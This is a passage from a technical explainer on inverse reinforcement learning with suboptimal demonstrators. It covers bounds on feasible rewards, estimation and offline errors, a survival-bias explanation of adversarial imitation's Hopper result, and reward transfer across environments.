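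To choose a useful reward from the set, Kim and colleagues maximize the experts' average lead over a baseline policy that they know or assume to be worse, an approach described earlier. This avoids constant rewards and discourages dilution, which would shrink the lead.

In the route example, the left route is the baseline and both weights lie between −1 and 1. If the limit on the traveller's suboptimality is zero, the learner selects the weights (−1, 0.5), under which the middle and right routes tie. A limit of 0.15 allows the traveller to be suboptimal, so the learner selects (−1, 1), under which the right route beats the middle by 0.1.

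The limit also restricts extrapolation. With the fourth route available, weights of (−1, 1) would leave the traveller 0.8 short of the best route, far more than the limit allows. The learner instead selects weights of about (0.12, 0.69), which give the fourth route and the right route equal values. It therefore doesn't clearly prefer the worse route, but it still needs another way to break the tie.

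### Experts who each know part of the task

Kim and colleagues tested their method on a 20-by-20 grid with 20 portals, each of which moves an agent from its entrance to a distant exit. In one experiment, the first expert knew one portal, the second knew two, and so on up to the last, who knew all 20. In another, each expert knew a different single portal. All the limits were 0.1. The table shows the optimal policy's average shortfall under the inferred reward.

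| Experts | Method | 1 expert | 20 experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Increasingly skilled | Upper limits and baseline | 0.428 | 0.002 |
| Increasingly skilled | Maximum entropy | 0.594 | 0.330 |
| One portal each | Upper limits and baseline | 0.389 | 0.043 |
| One portal each | Maximum entropy | 0.564 | 0.550 |

None of the experts with one portal each comes close to optimal. Adding experts hardly improved the maximum-entropy method, because it fits their average behavior.

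However, a constant reward would score a perfect zero on this measure. The baseline steers the method away from constant rewards, but the scores don't measure how well a policy trained on the inferred reward would perform. The experiment supports the claim that the method stops underrating optimal behaviour, but gives only indirect evidence that a learner would beat the experts.

In the language-model experiment described earlier, the experts wrote a placeholder for any tool they didn't know, and the baseline used the placeholder for every call. The inferred reward ranked the correct sequence of calls above a nearly correct one 63.7% of the time with one expert and 75.2% with all five. The maximum-entropy method averaged 32.3%. This test involves distinguishing good responses from worse ones, but Kim and colleagues didn't use the reward to train a model to write responses.

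They also argue that ranking methods can fail even when every comparison is correct. In their example, one expert always takes the best action, two almost always take a mediocre action, and another always takes the worst. The data rank each of the other three above the worst expert, but don't compare the best expert with the mediocre ones. T-REX then gives all the reward to the mediocre action, because more comparisons favour it. Adding the two missing comparisons corrects the result, so the problem here is more the incomplete ranking than ranking itself.

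### Where the limits come from

We may not know how far each expert is from optimal. Kim and colleagues suggest starting with loose limits and tightening them while monitoring performance on separate data. But measuring that performance requires some information about the true reward. If the limits reach zero, the learner again assumes that every expert is optimal.

Beliaev and Pedarsani (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators*, estimate each expert's skill from the demonstrations instead. They assume that each expert pursues the true reward plus a personal bias, and acts with some individual degree of randomness. But we can add any amount to the true reward and subtract it from every expert's bias without changing the predicted behaviour, so we can't use the demonstrations to separate a bias that all the experts share from the true reward.

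Comparisons with a stated margin are more informative than upper limits. If we know that one expert beats another by at least 0.1, a reward diluted too far violates that margin. Kim and colleagues show that margins add up along a chain. If A beats B by 0.05 and B beats C by 0.1, the best and worst policies must differ by at least 0.15 under every remaining reward. This excludes constant and nearly constant rewards. The learner is also guaranteed to improve on C by copying A, but A may still be optimal under some of the remaining rewards.

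### Adding weaker experts to an optimal one

Poiani, Curti and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Sub-optimal Experts*, also use upper limits, but keep an optimal expert in the data. Their example is a racing team that observes professionals, test drivers and beginners. The team knows a limit on how much worse each weaker driver does than the professional from any starting state.

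Suppose the optimal expert takes action A in some state, a weaker expert takes action B there, and they behave identically afterwards. The optimal expert's behaviour shows only that A is at least as good as B. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, A's reward could exceed B's by up to 1. If the weaker expert's stated limit on suboptimality is 0.1, that difference can be at most 0.1. The learner therefore learns most from a weaker expert that behaves very differently from the optimal expert but does almost as well.

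Poiani and colleagues show that each weaker expert limits the penalties A(s, a) in the earlier construction of feasible rewards. The weaker expert's expected discounted total of penalties can't exceed the stated limit on its suboptimality. This constrains the penalties only for actions that the weaker expert takes and the optimal expert avoids. Using this extra information also requires more demonstrations, potentially many more if the weaker experts act unpredictably.

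Poiani and colleagues prove that the feasible set can shrink considerably, but it loses only rewards that create large differences in value between policies. We can scale down any feasible reward until it satisfies the limits on the weaker experts' suboptimality, without changing how it ranks policies. The weaker experts can therefore show how much the optimal expert's choices matter, but every remaining reward still makes that expert optimal.

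## When the optimized policy scores above the expert

Premise 2 was that the learner knows the expert's policy and the environment's dynamics exactly. Real learners have a limited number of recorded runs, and often a model of the environment they fitted themselves. With this imperfect knowledge, a learner can find a policy that scores above the expert even though it chose the reward to make the expert optimal.

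If the inferred reward is feasible in the real environment, no policy can achieve a higher return under it than the expert does. So if the optimized policy scores higher, either the reward is not feasible or the learner has misestimated a return. Neither possibility shows that the policy is better under the true reward. When the expert is suboptimal, the true reward is not feasible, but many misleading rewards aren't either.

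### How much estimation error can produce

Suppose the learner estimates the expert's feature expectations from demonstrations and gets μ̂_E instead of the correct μ_E. It then picks weights w that make the estimate optimal, so that w · μ(π) ≤ w · μ̂_E for every policy π. The learner's apparent gain over the real expert is

w · μ(π) − w · μ_E ≤ w · (μ̂_E − μ_E) ≤ ‖w‖₁ × (the largest error in any feature).

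Here ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the weights. The first inequality replaces w · μ(π) with w · μ̂_E, which is at least as large. The second holds because each weight multiplies an error no larger than the largest error.

The gain appears only when someone scores the expert again on fresh runs, since no policy can beat the original estimate of the expert's score. The table shows two learners who each watched three trips by one of the travellers from the discussion of error models. Each traveller takes a favourite route half the time, the right route for the first traveller and the middle route for the second. Each learner happened to see only the favourite route, which has a one in eight chance of happening over three trips.

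| Traveller | Trips watched | Inferred weights | Largest feature error | Gain under inferred reward | Gain under true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | Right, three times | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.18 | 0.085 | 0.085 |
| Second | Middle, three times | (−1, 0) | 0.09 | 0.09 | −0.035 |

Both learners mistook a small sample for a fixed habit. Both scored above the traveller under their inferred rewards, but only one improved on the traveller. The second learner's gain equals the largest feature error, so the bound can't be tightened in general.

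The bound can be large in longer tasks. Abbeel and Ng used Hoeffding's inequality to calculate how many demonstrations are needed. For 100 runs with ten features and γ = 0.9, it guarantees with 95% probability only that the largest error is below about 1.7. Returns in this example lie between −10 and 10. Typical errors are smaller, but sampling error alone could still produce a lead of 1 over the expert.

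### Restricted rewards and unfinished searches

A learner may also be unable to represent any useful feasible reward. In the earlier example, the fourth route, which scored (0.3, 0.5), left no nonzero weights that make the expert's middle route best. If the learner must choose weights of length 1, some route will always score at least 0.1 above the expert's under those weights. The weights (−0.6, 0.8) give exactly this lead to both the right route and the fourth. Under the true reward, the right route is 0.15 better than the expert's and the fourth is 0.20 worse.

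For large problems, Kim and colleagues fit one neural network to the reward and another to the table v(s), and replace the constraints on each expert's suboptimality with penalties. Training can then increase the lead over the baseline policy by slightly violating a constraint, so the final reward may also lie slightly outside the set that the constraints define.

Incomplete optimization can also lead the learner to accept an infeasible reward. Suppose the learner accepts a reward because a search finds no policy that beats the expert, but the search can miss the best return by up to κ. The expert could then be suboptimal by as much as κ under that reward, and a longer search could find a policy that beats the expert by that much. Such a policy would show that the reward was never feasible.

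### States and actions missing from the data

The errors can be much larger when the learner must learn from a fixed dataset (the offline setting). In the walker example, the expert always moves on, so the demonstrations never show where "go home" leads. Suppose the learner's model wrongly predicts that "go home" leads from home straight to the market. With rewards of 0, −5 and 1 for home, road and market, the learner expects to skip the road and earn 0.9 × 10 = 9, compared with the expert's 3.6. It actually stays at home forever and earns 0. The reward was feasible, and the entire apparent gain of 5.4 came from one wrong prediction.

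Optimization tends to pick out such errors. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that actions outside the dataset can receive unrealistically high value estimates because no data correct them. Suppose ten untried actions are each worth exactly as much as the expert's, and each estimate is equally likely to be 0.1 too high or 0.1 too low. If the errors are independent, there is a 1,023 in 1,024 chance that at least one action looks better than the expert's, in which case the learner will choose an action that only looks better.

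In *Offline Inverse RL*, Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli (2024) work out what a learner can know about the feasible set in this setting from two datasets, one from the expert and one from a policy that may explore more. If the data leave out some actions, even unlimited data from the same policies can't show where those actions lead, so the learner can't determine the feasible set exactly. It can still find a smaller set that lies inside the feasible set and a larger set that contains it. The smaller set contains the rewards that make the expert optimal under all dynamics consistent with the data, and the larger set contains the rewards that do so under at least one.

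Their algorithm, PIRLO, also allows for sampling error in the parts of the environment that the data do cover. With high probability, it correctly sorts rewards into feasible, infeasible and undecided. We can use this to interpret a score above the expert:

- If the reward is feasible, the score must be a misestimate.
- If the reward is infeasible, some policy really does beat the expert under it, though perhaps not the learner's policy, and perhaps not under the true reward.
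- If the reward is undecided, the data can't settle the matter.

The learner cannot tell from the demonstrations alone whether the walker's rewards of 0, −5 and 1 are feasible. They are under the real dynamics, but they wouldn't be if "go home" led to the market.

Few rewards are certain to be feasible when the only data come from an expert who always takes the same action in a given state. Lazzati and colleagues prove that, in each state the expert visits, any such reward must be at least as high for the expert's action as for every other action. If another action had a higher immediate reward and led to the same next state, it would be the better choice, and the learner can't rule that out. The learner therefore can't be sure that a reward is feasible if it requires the expert to pass up a larger immediate reward for a later benefit. Lazzati and colleagues note that this brings inverse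 reinforcement learning closer to copying the expert's actions. *Reward Compatibility* points out that many experts are deterministic or nearly so, which is why it also uses a second, more exploratory dataset.

Other methods counter overestimation by scoring unfamiliar behaviour conservatively. *BiCQL-ML* (2025) uses conservative value estimates while it infers the reward, and *SR-Reward* (2025) lowers the reward for unfamiliar states and actions close to the demonstrations. This should produce fewer false gains, but it also discourages the learner from trying anything better than the expert's behaviour.

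### Comparing inferred and true returns

*Learning from Suboptimal Demonstration via Self-Supervised Reward Regression* reports correlations of 0.94 to 0.97 between the returns predicted by its inferred rewards and the true returns for three simulated robots. Policies trained on those rewards improved on the demonstrations by 141% to 192%, compared with 39% to 89% for D-REX.

The correlations come from demonstrations, noisy runs and separate test runs. They don't guarantee that the inferred return is accurate for the final policy, which the learner selects because that return is high. The true returns of the trained policies are therefore better evidence of improvement.

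But beating the demonstrations doesn't show that the inferred reward was accurate. For D-REX on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, the paper gives the correlation between the inferred and true rewards as 0.797 in its introduction and −0.023 in its results. If the lower figure is right, D-REX beat the demonstrations with a reward almost uncorrelated with the true one.

### Why did adversarial imitation beat the expert on Hopper?

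One result from the original D-REX experiments seems to contradict the limits on imitation. Generative adversarial imitation learning, which Brown and colleagues also tested, reached an average true return of 2,700 on Hopper, while the demonstrations averaged 1,029 and the best one reached 1,168.

Brown and colleagues measured the gain with the true reward, so it was real. It is also consistent with the theory, which guarantees a score equal to the expert's only for policies that match the expert's occupancy measure. This policy scored higher, so it can't have matched. The remaining question is why the mismatch helped.

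Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) offer a possible explanation in *Discriminator-Actor-Critic*. A common version of adversarial imitation gives the learner a reward of −log(1 − D), where D is the classifier's probability that a state and action came from the expert. This reward is never negative and stops when the episode ends, so the learner benefits from prolonging the episode, whatever the classifier has learned.

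They illustrate this with an expert who goes from state 1 to state 2 and then to a goal, where the episode ends. Another policy goes from state 1 to state 2, back to state 1 and to state 2 again before reaching the goal. An ideal classifier would assign rewards of about 0.30 for moving from state 1 to state 2, 0.48 for reaching the goal and close to 0 for going back. With γ = 0.99, the expert's return is 0.30 + 0.99 × 0.48, or about 0.77. The looping policy collects the 0.30 twice and earns about 1.06, so it scores higher than the expert under the inferred reward even though it takes twice as long to reach the goal.

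On *Hopper*, staying alive is part of the true objective. According to Gymnasium's documentation, the robot receives a reward of 1 for each step it stays upright, plus its forward speed, minus a small penalty for effort. The episode ends when it falls, or after 1,000 steps. Kostrikov and colleagues replaced the classifier with one that always output 0.5, so the learner received the same positive reward at every step until it fell. Without any demonstrations, it reached a true return of around 1,000, about a third of their expert's.

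Survival alone can't account for the score of 2,700, though. If Brown and colleagues' version of Hopper used the same scoring, staying upright earned at most 1,000 points, so at least 1,700 must have come from moving forward, or about 13.6 metres per episode.

Whether survival explains the rest depends on how long the demonstrations lasted. If they lasted about 380 steps, the expert earned roughly 2.7 per step, and a learner that copied its pace but stayed upright for all 1,000 steps would score about 2,700. If they lasted the full 1,000 steps, the expert already had the whole survival bonus and barely moved, so the learner must have scored higher by moving faster.

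Brown and colleagues trained their copy of the expert on a 1,000-step trajectory, but don't say whether this was one episode or several. The average and best demonstration scores differ on Hopper but are identical on half-cheetah, where episodes never end early. This is weak evidence that the Hopper scores cover several episodes, perhaps short ones.

Other evidence is also incomplete. On half-cheetah, where a survival bias can't help, adversarial imitation scored 85 and the demonstration scored 188. This fits the survival explanation, but the two tasks differ in other ways. In their earlier T-REX experiments, Brown and colleagues scored only the distance travelled, which excludes the survival bonus, and adversarial imitation usually failed to beat the average demonstration. But a robot that stays upright longer also has more time to travel, so measuring distance doesn't completely remove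 the effect of survival.

Brown and colleagues used a standard implementation of adversarial imitation but don't state its form of reward. They didn't include Hopper in their test of an agent rewarded only for surviving. The 2,700 score, like their other scores, is from the best of three training runs.

If the survival explanation is right, the learner improved because the form of its reward contained a correct assumption about the task. This resembles knowing the sign of a feature, except that nobody chose the assumption on purpose. The same assumption can be wrong for another task. When Kostrikov and colleagues tested this form of reward on a robot arm that had to complete its tasks quickly, the learner failed completely despite having 600 human demonstrations.

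### Telling a real gain from an error

The simplest check is to run the learner's policy in the real environment, collect fresh demonstrations from the expert, and compute both returns under the inferred reward. If the learner's lead disappears, it probably came from sampling error or a faulty model of the environment. If the lead remains over enough runs to rule out chance, the expert isn't optimal under the inferred reward, though the learner's policy may still be worse than the expert's under the true reward.

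Training a learner without demonstrations, on a fixed reward for each step, would show how much of a gain comes from the algorithm and the rules for ending an episode. Fixed-length episodes provide another test. Kostrikov and colleagues correct the survival bias by also learning a reward for the state after an episode ends. But the documentation for imitation, a research software library, points out that the ending rule still reveals information about the true reward, and recommends evaluating these methods only on fixed-length episodes. The library's paper, *imitation* (2022), lists a version of Hopper in which a fall doesn't end the episode. Repeating the adversarial imitation experiment there would test the survival explanation directly.

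Results should also hold in more than one version of a task. *Can we hop in general?* (2024) trained four algorithms on the true rewards of three Hopper variants and found that both the scores and the ranking of the algorithms changed between variants. Removing early endings made little difference to two of the algorithms, so the ending rule doesn't explain most of the variation.

To show that a policy is better under the true reward, we need a measure of that reward that was not used in training or in choosing which run to report. *Learning from Suboptimal Demonstration via Self-Supervised Reward Regression* taught a physical robot a topspin stroke in table tennis. The robot's returns were 32% faster than the user's demonstrations and had 40% more topspin. Speed and topspin can be measured without the inferred reward, but they leave out other qualities of a good shot, such as where the ball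 lands.

When no such convenient measure exists, people can compare runs by the learner and the expert without knowing which is which. If the two were equally good, the learner would win at least 15 of 20 independent comparisons only about 2% of the time.

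## New environments and more capable learners

Premise 3 was that the learner acts in the same environment as the expert and chooses from the same policies. If the learner can do something the expert couldn't, it can beat the expert's recorded behaviour even under a feasible reward and with no estimation error. A learner with fewer options than the expert still can't do this, because the original argument covers every policy it has.

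### What a reward offers that a copied policy does not

In the walker example, with rewards of 0, −5 and 1 for home, road and market, the expert's walk from home earns 3.6, and no walker can do better. A learner that also has a boat from home straight to the market can earn 0.9 × 10 = 9, although nobody demonstrated the trip. If it had only copied the expert's actions, it would still walk.

Better control also counts as a change in the environment's dynamics. A robot with steadier hands than its trainer may choose the same actions but carry them out more reliably, which changes the probabilities of the next states in the model.

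In *Provably Efficient Learning of Transferable Rewards*, Metelli, Ramponi and colleagues (2021) tested this advantage on a three-by-three grid with an obstacle in the middle that threw the agent back with some probability. The best policy goes straight through when that probability is 0 and goes around when it is 1. The expert acted at a probability of 0.8, and the learners then had to act at 0, 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8. The copied policy did worse the more the new grid differed from the old one, while the inferred reward led to an optimal policy.

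Economists have a similar reason for wanting to know people's rewards. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) cites Robert Lucas, who argued in 1976 that people change their decision rules when government policy changes. A model fitted to behaviour under the old policy may then fail under the new one, but someone who knows what people are trying to achieve can work out how they will adapt.

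### Two standards of comparison

The learner's boat trip earns 5.4 more than the expert's walk, but only because the learner has a boat. An expert who optimizes the same reward would also take the boat if it had one, and would also earn 9. Premise 3 would then hold again and the original argument would apply, so the learner couldn't beat the expert under that reward.

The right comparison depends on the purpose. The expert's actual behaviour is a sensible standard if no human could react as fast as the learner. But if the expert could easily have the same equipment, comparing the learner with the expert's old behaviour exaggerates what the learner has achieved.

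Theoretical work on transfer mostly uses the stricter standard. Lazzati and Metelli, for example, measure how far the learner falls short of the best policy for the true reward in the new environment. This shortfall can't be negative, so the learner can at best match an optimal expert who has the new options.

A learner can improve on the expert's old behaviour only by using options that the expert didn't have. Under a feasible reward, the expert already got the highest return available in the old environment, so a policy can get a higher return only if the expert could not have achieved its occupancy measure. Any option that the expert had and rejected ranks no higher than the one it chose, so a new environment doesn't help the learner correct the expert's old mistakes.

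### A new route

Suppose a fourth road opens for the traveller, with scores of 0.5 for time saved and 0.9 for safety. This road replaces the extra routes in earlier examples. The table shows the value of each of the four routes under the true weights and under two pairs of weights that the learner might infer from the old choices.

| Route | Time saved | Safety | True value | Value under (−1, 0) | Value under (−1, −0.7) |
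|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.55 | −0.90 | −1.04 |
| Middle (the expert's choice) | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.60 | −0.60 | −1.02 |
| Right | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.75 | −0.70 | −1.26 |
| New | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.70 | −0.50 | −1.13 |

Both inferred pairs make the middle route the best of the original three, so the old choices give no reason to prefer one pair over the other. This didn't matter while the learner could copy the expert. Now the learner's best route depends on which pair it uses, because the new route is 0.10 better than the middle one under (−1, 0) but 0.11 worse under (−1, −0.7).

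If we fix the weight on time at −1, the feasible weights on safety run from −0.75 to 0.5, and the learner prefers the new route whenever the weight on safety is above −1/3. Ng and Russell's gap criterion selected −1/3 in the original problem. Under that reward, the new and middle routes tie at −0.8, so the choice would again depend on a tie-breaking rule.

A learner that infers (−1, 0) takes the new route and beats the expert's old choice by 0.10 under the true reward as well. But it chooses the new route for being the slowest, which the traveller doesn't want. The gain isn't guaranteed across the feasible set, since (−1, −0.7) is also feasible. The right-hand route is still the best of the four under the true reward, but no feasible reward ranks it above the middle route.

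Metelli and colleagues avoid the ambiguity by assuming that every reward feasible in the old environment is also feasible in the new one, meaning that it makes the expert's behaviour there optimal. Adding the new route violates this assumption. A traveller with weights (−1, 0) would switch to it, while one with weights (−1, −0.7) would stay on the middle route. Whichever traveller is the expert, the other's weights don't make the expert's choice optimal.

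They consider the assumption unavoidable when the learner sees only one environment, because an expert's choice shows that an action is best but not by how much. With the assumption in place, they limit the number of samples needed to estimate action values in the new environment to within ε. Apart from logarithmic factors, the limit is proportional to

γ² × (number of states) × (number of actions) / ((1 − γ)²(1 − γ′)²ε²),

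where γ and γ′ are the old and new discount factors. Raising both from 0.9 to 0.99 multiplies it by about 12,000. More samples reduce the estimation error, but they can't make the assumption true.

In *Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Hao, van der Laan and colleagues (2026) consider cars that learn from drivers on a closed test track and must then drive on city streets. They point out that the transferred reward they want to estimate is defined only after we fix a normalization, a rule that picks one reward from the many that fit the drivers' behavior.

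### Watching the expert in several environments

A second environment can settle a question that the first leaves open. The walker's behaviour is also optimal under rewards of 0 for home, 2 for the road and 1 for the market. The road then has the highest reward, but the walker can't stay there. Under these rewards the walk earns 9.9 and the boat trip only 9, so a learner can't determine from the walk alone whether to take the boat.

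Suppose we also watch the expert in an environment where it could rest on the road, and it still moves on. Moving on leads to a state worth 10 R(market), while resting leads to one worth R(road) + 9 R(market). If the expert is optimal, R(market) must be at least R(road). The boat trip replaces one visit to the road with one to the market, so its advantage over the walk is 0.9 × (R(market) − R(road)). The boat is therefore at least as good as the walk under every reward that fits both environments. It isn't guaranteed to be strictly better, because a constant reward still fits.

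In *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Amin, Jiang and Singh (2017) show how quickly a learner that designs the tasks can identify a reward. They divide the reward into a hidden part that a person applies in every task, such as courtesy on the road, and a known part specific to each task, such as points for parking. In their construction, the person starts in one of several states and can stay there or leave for a reference state worth 0. The learner adds a known bonus or penalty to each state and observes whether the person stays.

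If the person stays in a state when the penalty is 0.3, the hidden reward there is at least 0.3. Each observation halves the remaining range, and a single task tests every state at once. Ten tasks can therefore narrow each hidden reward from between −1 and 1 to an interval about 0.002 wide. The known rewards also fix the scale, so the only ambiguity left is an added constant.

If someone else chooses the tasks, the learner proposes a policy, and the person demonstrates the optimal one only if the proposal loses more than ε. The learner keeps an ellipsoid that contains the possible rewards and plans with the reward at its centre. Each correction rules out the half of the ellipsoid in which the learner's policy would have been better than the person's, and the learner draws a new, smaller ellipsoid around the rest. With d features, Amin and colleagues prove that the learner needs at most

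2d(d + 1) × log(4√d / ε)

corrections. With two suitably scaled features and ε = 0.1, that is 48. The learner may never identify the reward if the tasks are too similar, but it will stop making large mistakes on them. This result requires the person to be optimal in every task.

### When the expert acts partly at random

Cao and colleagues instead use the maximum-entropy model of the expert, with its bonus for randomness multiplied by λ. A constant reward then fits only an expert who chooses all actions equally often. But one environment still leaves a great deal open. For an observed policy π, we can choose any number v(s) for each state, and the reward

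r(s, a) = λ log π(a | s) + v(s) − γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) v(s′)

will explain the expert's behaviour. The terms in v are a form of potential-based shaping, averaged over the next states that the old dynamics produce. They leave the expert's preferences unchanged in the old environment but can change them in a new one.

The earlier walker example shows the problem with the shaped reward, which is −4.5 for setting out from home and 0 for being on the road. Suppose mud now makes half of all attempts to move on from the road fail. Under the original rewards of 0, −5 and 1, setting out is worth −0.82 and staying at home is worth 0. The shaped reward doesn't penalize extra time on the road, so setting out appears to be worth 2.86, and the learner sets out when it should stay at home.

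A second environment gives another equation for the same reward, with its own values ṽ(s). Subtracting one equation from the other removes the reward and leaves one linear equation for each state and action, with two unknowns per state. If the environments differ enough, the solution determines the reward up to an added constant. Changing the discount factor can also be enough. If the environments are nearly alike, small errors in the observed policies can cause large errors in the inferred reward.

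Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2024), in *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, extend this work to finite demonstrations. They compare the reward changes that do not affect behaviour in each environment. If these changes are nearly the same in two environments, a reward learned in one transfers well to the other. Adding a constant to the reward never affects behaviour, but if the other changes are very different, a reward learned from both environments together transfers to any dynamics.

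*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, November 2026) added a way to choose where to watch the expert. The learner estimates which available environment would reveal most about the parts of the reward that are still uncertain, and requests the next demonstration there. In a maze task, it often chose mazes with no route to any goal. In those mazes, the expert wanders at random, which reveals that it is indifferent between the ordinary cells.

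They tested several methods on small random environments with 20 states and five actions. They gave each method 100 demonstrations from up to ten training environments, then measured its largest shortfall across 1,000 new ones. The two columns give these shortfalls, multiplied by 100, for training environments that differed from each other evenly or unevenly.

| Method | Even differences | Uneven differences |
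|---|---|---|
| Inferred reward, learner chooses the environments | 2.86 | 12.63 |
| Inferred reward, environments in rotation | 3.15 | 19.59 |
| Inferred reward, one environment | 18.18 | 24.36 |
| Copied policy, one environment | 15.05 | 20.01 |

Copying the expert's actions worked better than inferring a reward when the demonstrations came from only one environment, so an inferred reward does not automatically transfer better than a policy. Its advantage here came from having demonstrations in several environments.

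Villin and colleagues prove that the shortfall in a new environment has two parts. One shrinks in proportion to the number of demonstrations. The other comes from parts of the reward that matter in the new environment but don't affect behaviour in any of the old ones, so more demonstrations from the old environments can't reduce it.

### Choosing a central reward

If no further environments are available, the learner can average over the rewards that fit the expert's behavior. Lazzati and Metelli derive this average, or centroid. If the expert always takes the same action in a given state, the rescaled centroid assigns a reward of 1 to the expert's action and 0 to every other action in each state the expert visits.

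For a maximum-entropy expert, the average reward for an action is the logarithm of its probability. For a Boltzmann expert, it is the logarithm of the ratio of the action's probability to that of the most common action. The learner can estimate all three averages from demonstrations alone, without knowing the original dynamics. If the assumed model of the expert is correct, planning with the average reward in the original environment gives a policy that is optimal under the true reward.

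Averaging is a reasonable way to handle ignorance, but in experiments these rewards favoured repeating the expert's actions in a new environment. Lazzati and Metelli recorded an expert on a ten-by-ten grid and then reversed the arrow controls, so that "right" moved the agent left. The resulting policies still tried to repeat the expert's recorded actions in the cells it had visited. They were very similar to policies designed to match the expert's old occupancy measure as closely as the new dynamics allowed.

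The result also depends on which rewards we average over. Suppose each route has its own reward, equally likely to be anywhere between −1 and 1. Given that the middle route is the best of the original three, its expected reward is 0.5. The old choices carry no information about the new route, so the new route's expected reward is 0 and the learner stays on the middle route.

Suppose instead that the reward depends on the two features, with a weight of −1 on time and a weight on safety equally likely to be anywhere between −0.75 and 0.5. Under the average weights, (−1, −0.125), the new route is worth −0.61 and the middle one −0.68, so the learner switches to the new route. The demonstrations are the same in both cases, so the learner's decision to try something new comes from the assumption that the features describe the reward.

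### Errors that recur in every environment

These methods need a correct model of how the expert chooses. Metelli and colleagues assume that the expert is optimal, as do Amin and colleagues. Cao and colleagues, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, and the main results of Villin and colleagues allow randomness, but only the kind that a known bonus would produce. Lazzati and Metelli allow three models, but the learner must know which one is right. If the expert makes a systematic error that the model doesn't include, the learner may treat it as a preference and apply it to the new options.

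This can even produce a false guarantee. Suppose the new road scores 0.5 for time saved and 0.6 for safety, so it is as safe as the middle route but slower. Every nonzero feasible pair of weights has a negative weight on time, so the new road has a higher reward than the expert's route under all of them. With the weight on time fixed at −1, the guaranteed improvement is 0.10. Under the true reward, the new road is worth 0.55, which is 0.05 less than the expert's route. The calculation is correct, but the guarantee fails because the true reward isn't in the candidate set.

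More environments don't help if the expert makes the same error in all of them. Suppose another traveller would give time and safety equal weight on reflection, but always forgets about safety and takes the fastest road. The learner watches this traveller in a thousand towns and becomes very confident in weights of (1, 0), because they explain every choice. Given the original three routes, it takes the one on the left, which is 0.20 worse than the one on the right.

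Greater ability can then make the result worse. If the learner has a faster vehicle that opens a route with scores of 1 for time saved and 0 for safety, it will take that route because it best serves the expert's mistaken aim. The route's true value is 0.50, lower than the 0.55 of the left route that the traveller would have taken.

Villin and colleagues analyse a similar case, in which the expert acts in every environment as if it were optimizing a slightly wrong reward. The bound on the learner's shortfall then includes an extra term proportional to the expert's own worst shortfall, and they write that "No amount of demonstrations removes this bias."

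Errors that vary between environments are easier to detect. Suppose our original traveller takes the middle route only because it has never noticed the right one. In another town, it chooses the faster of two equally safe roads. Its choice at home implies a negative weight on time, which its choice in the other town rules out. Only weights of zero fit both choices, so the traveller either cares about neither time nor safety or is suboptimal in at least one town.

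The theorem by Cao and colleagues also allows that no single reward may fit both environments. The algorithm by Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour searches for the reward that minimizes the expert's total shortfall across environments, so when no reward fits exactly, it has to treat some of the behaviour as suboptimal. The learner may then have a reason to depart from what the expert did. But the conflict between the two towns doesn't show whether the traveller's mistake was taking the middle route at home or choosing the faster road in the other town.
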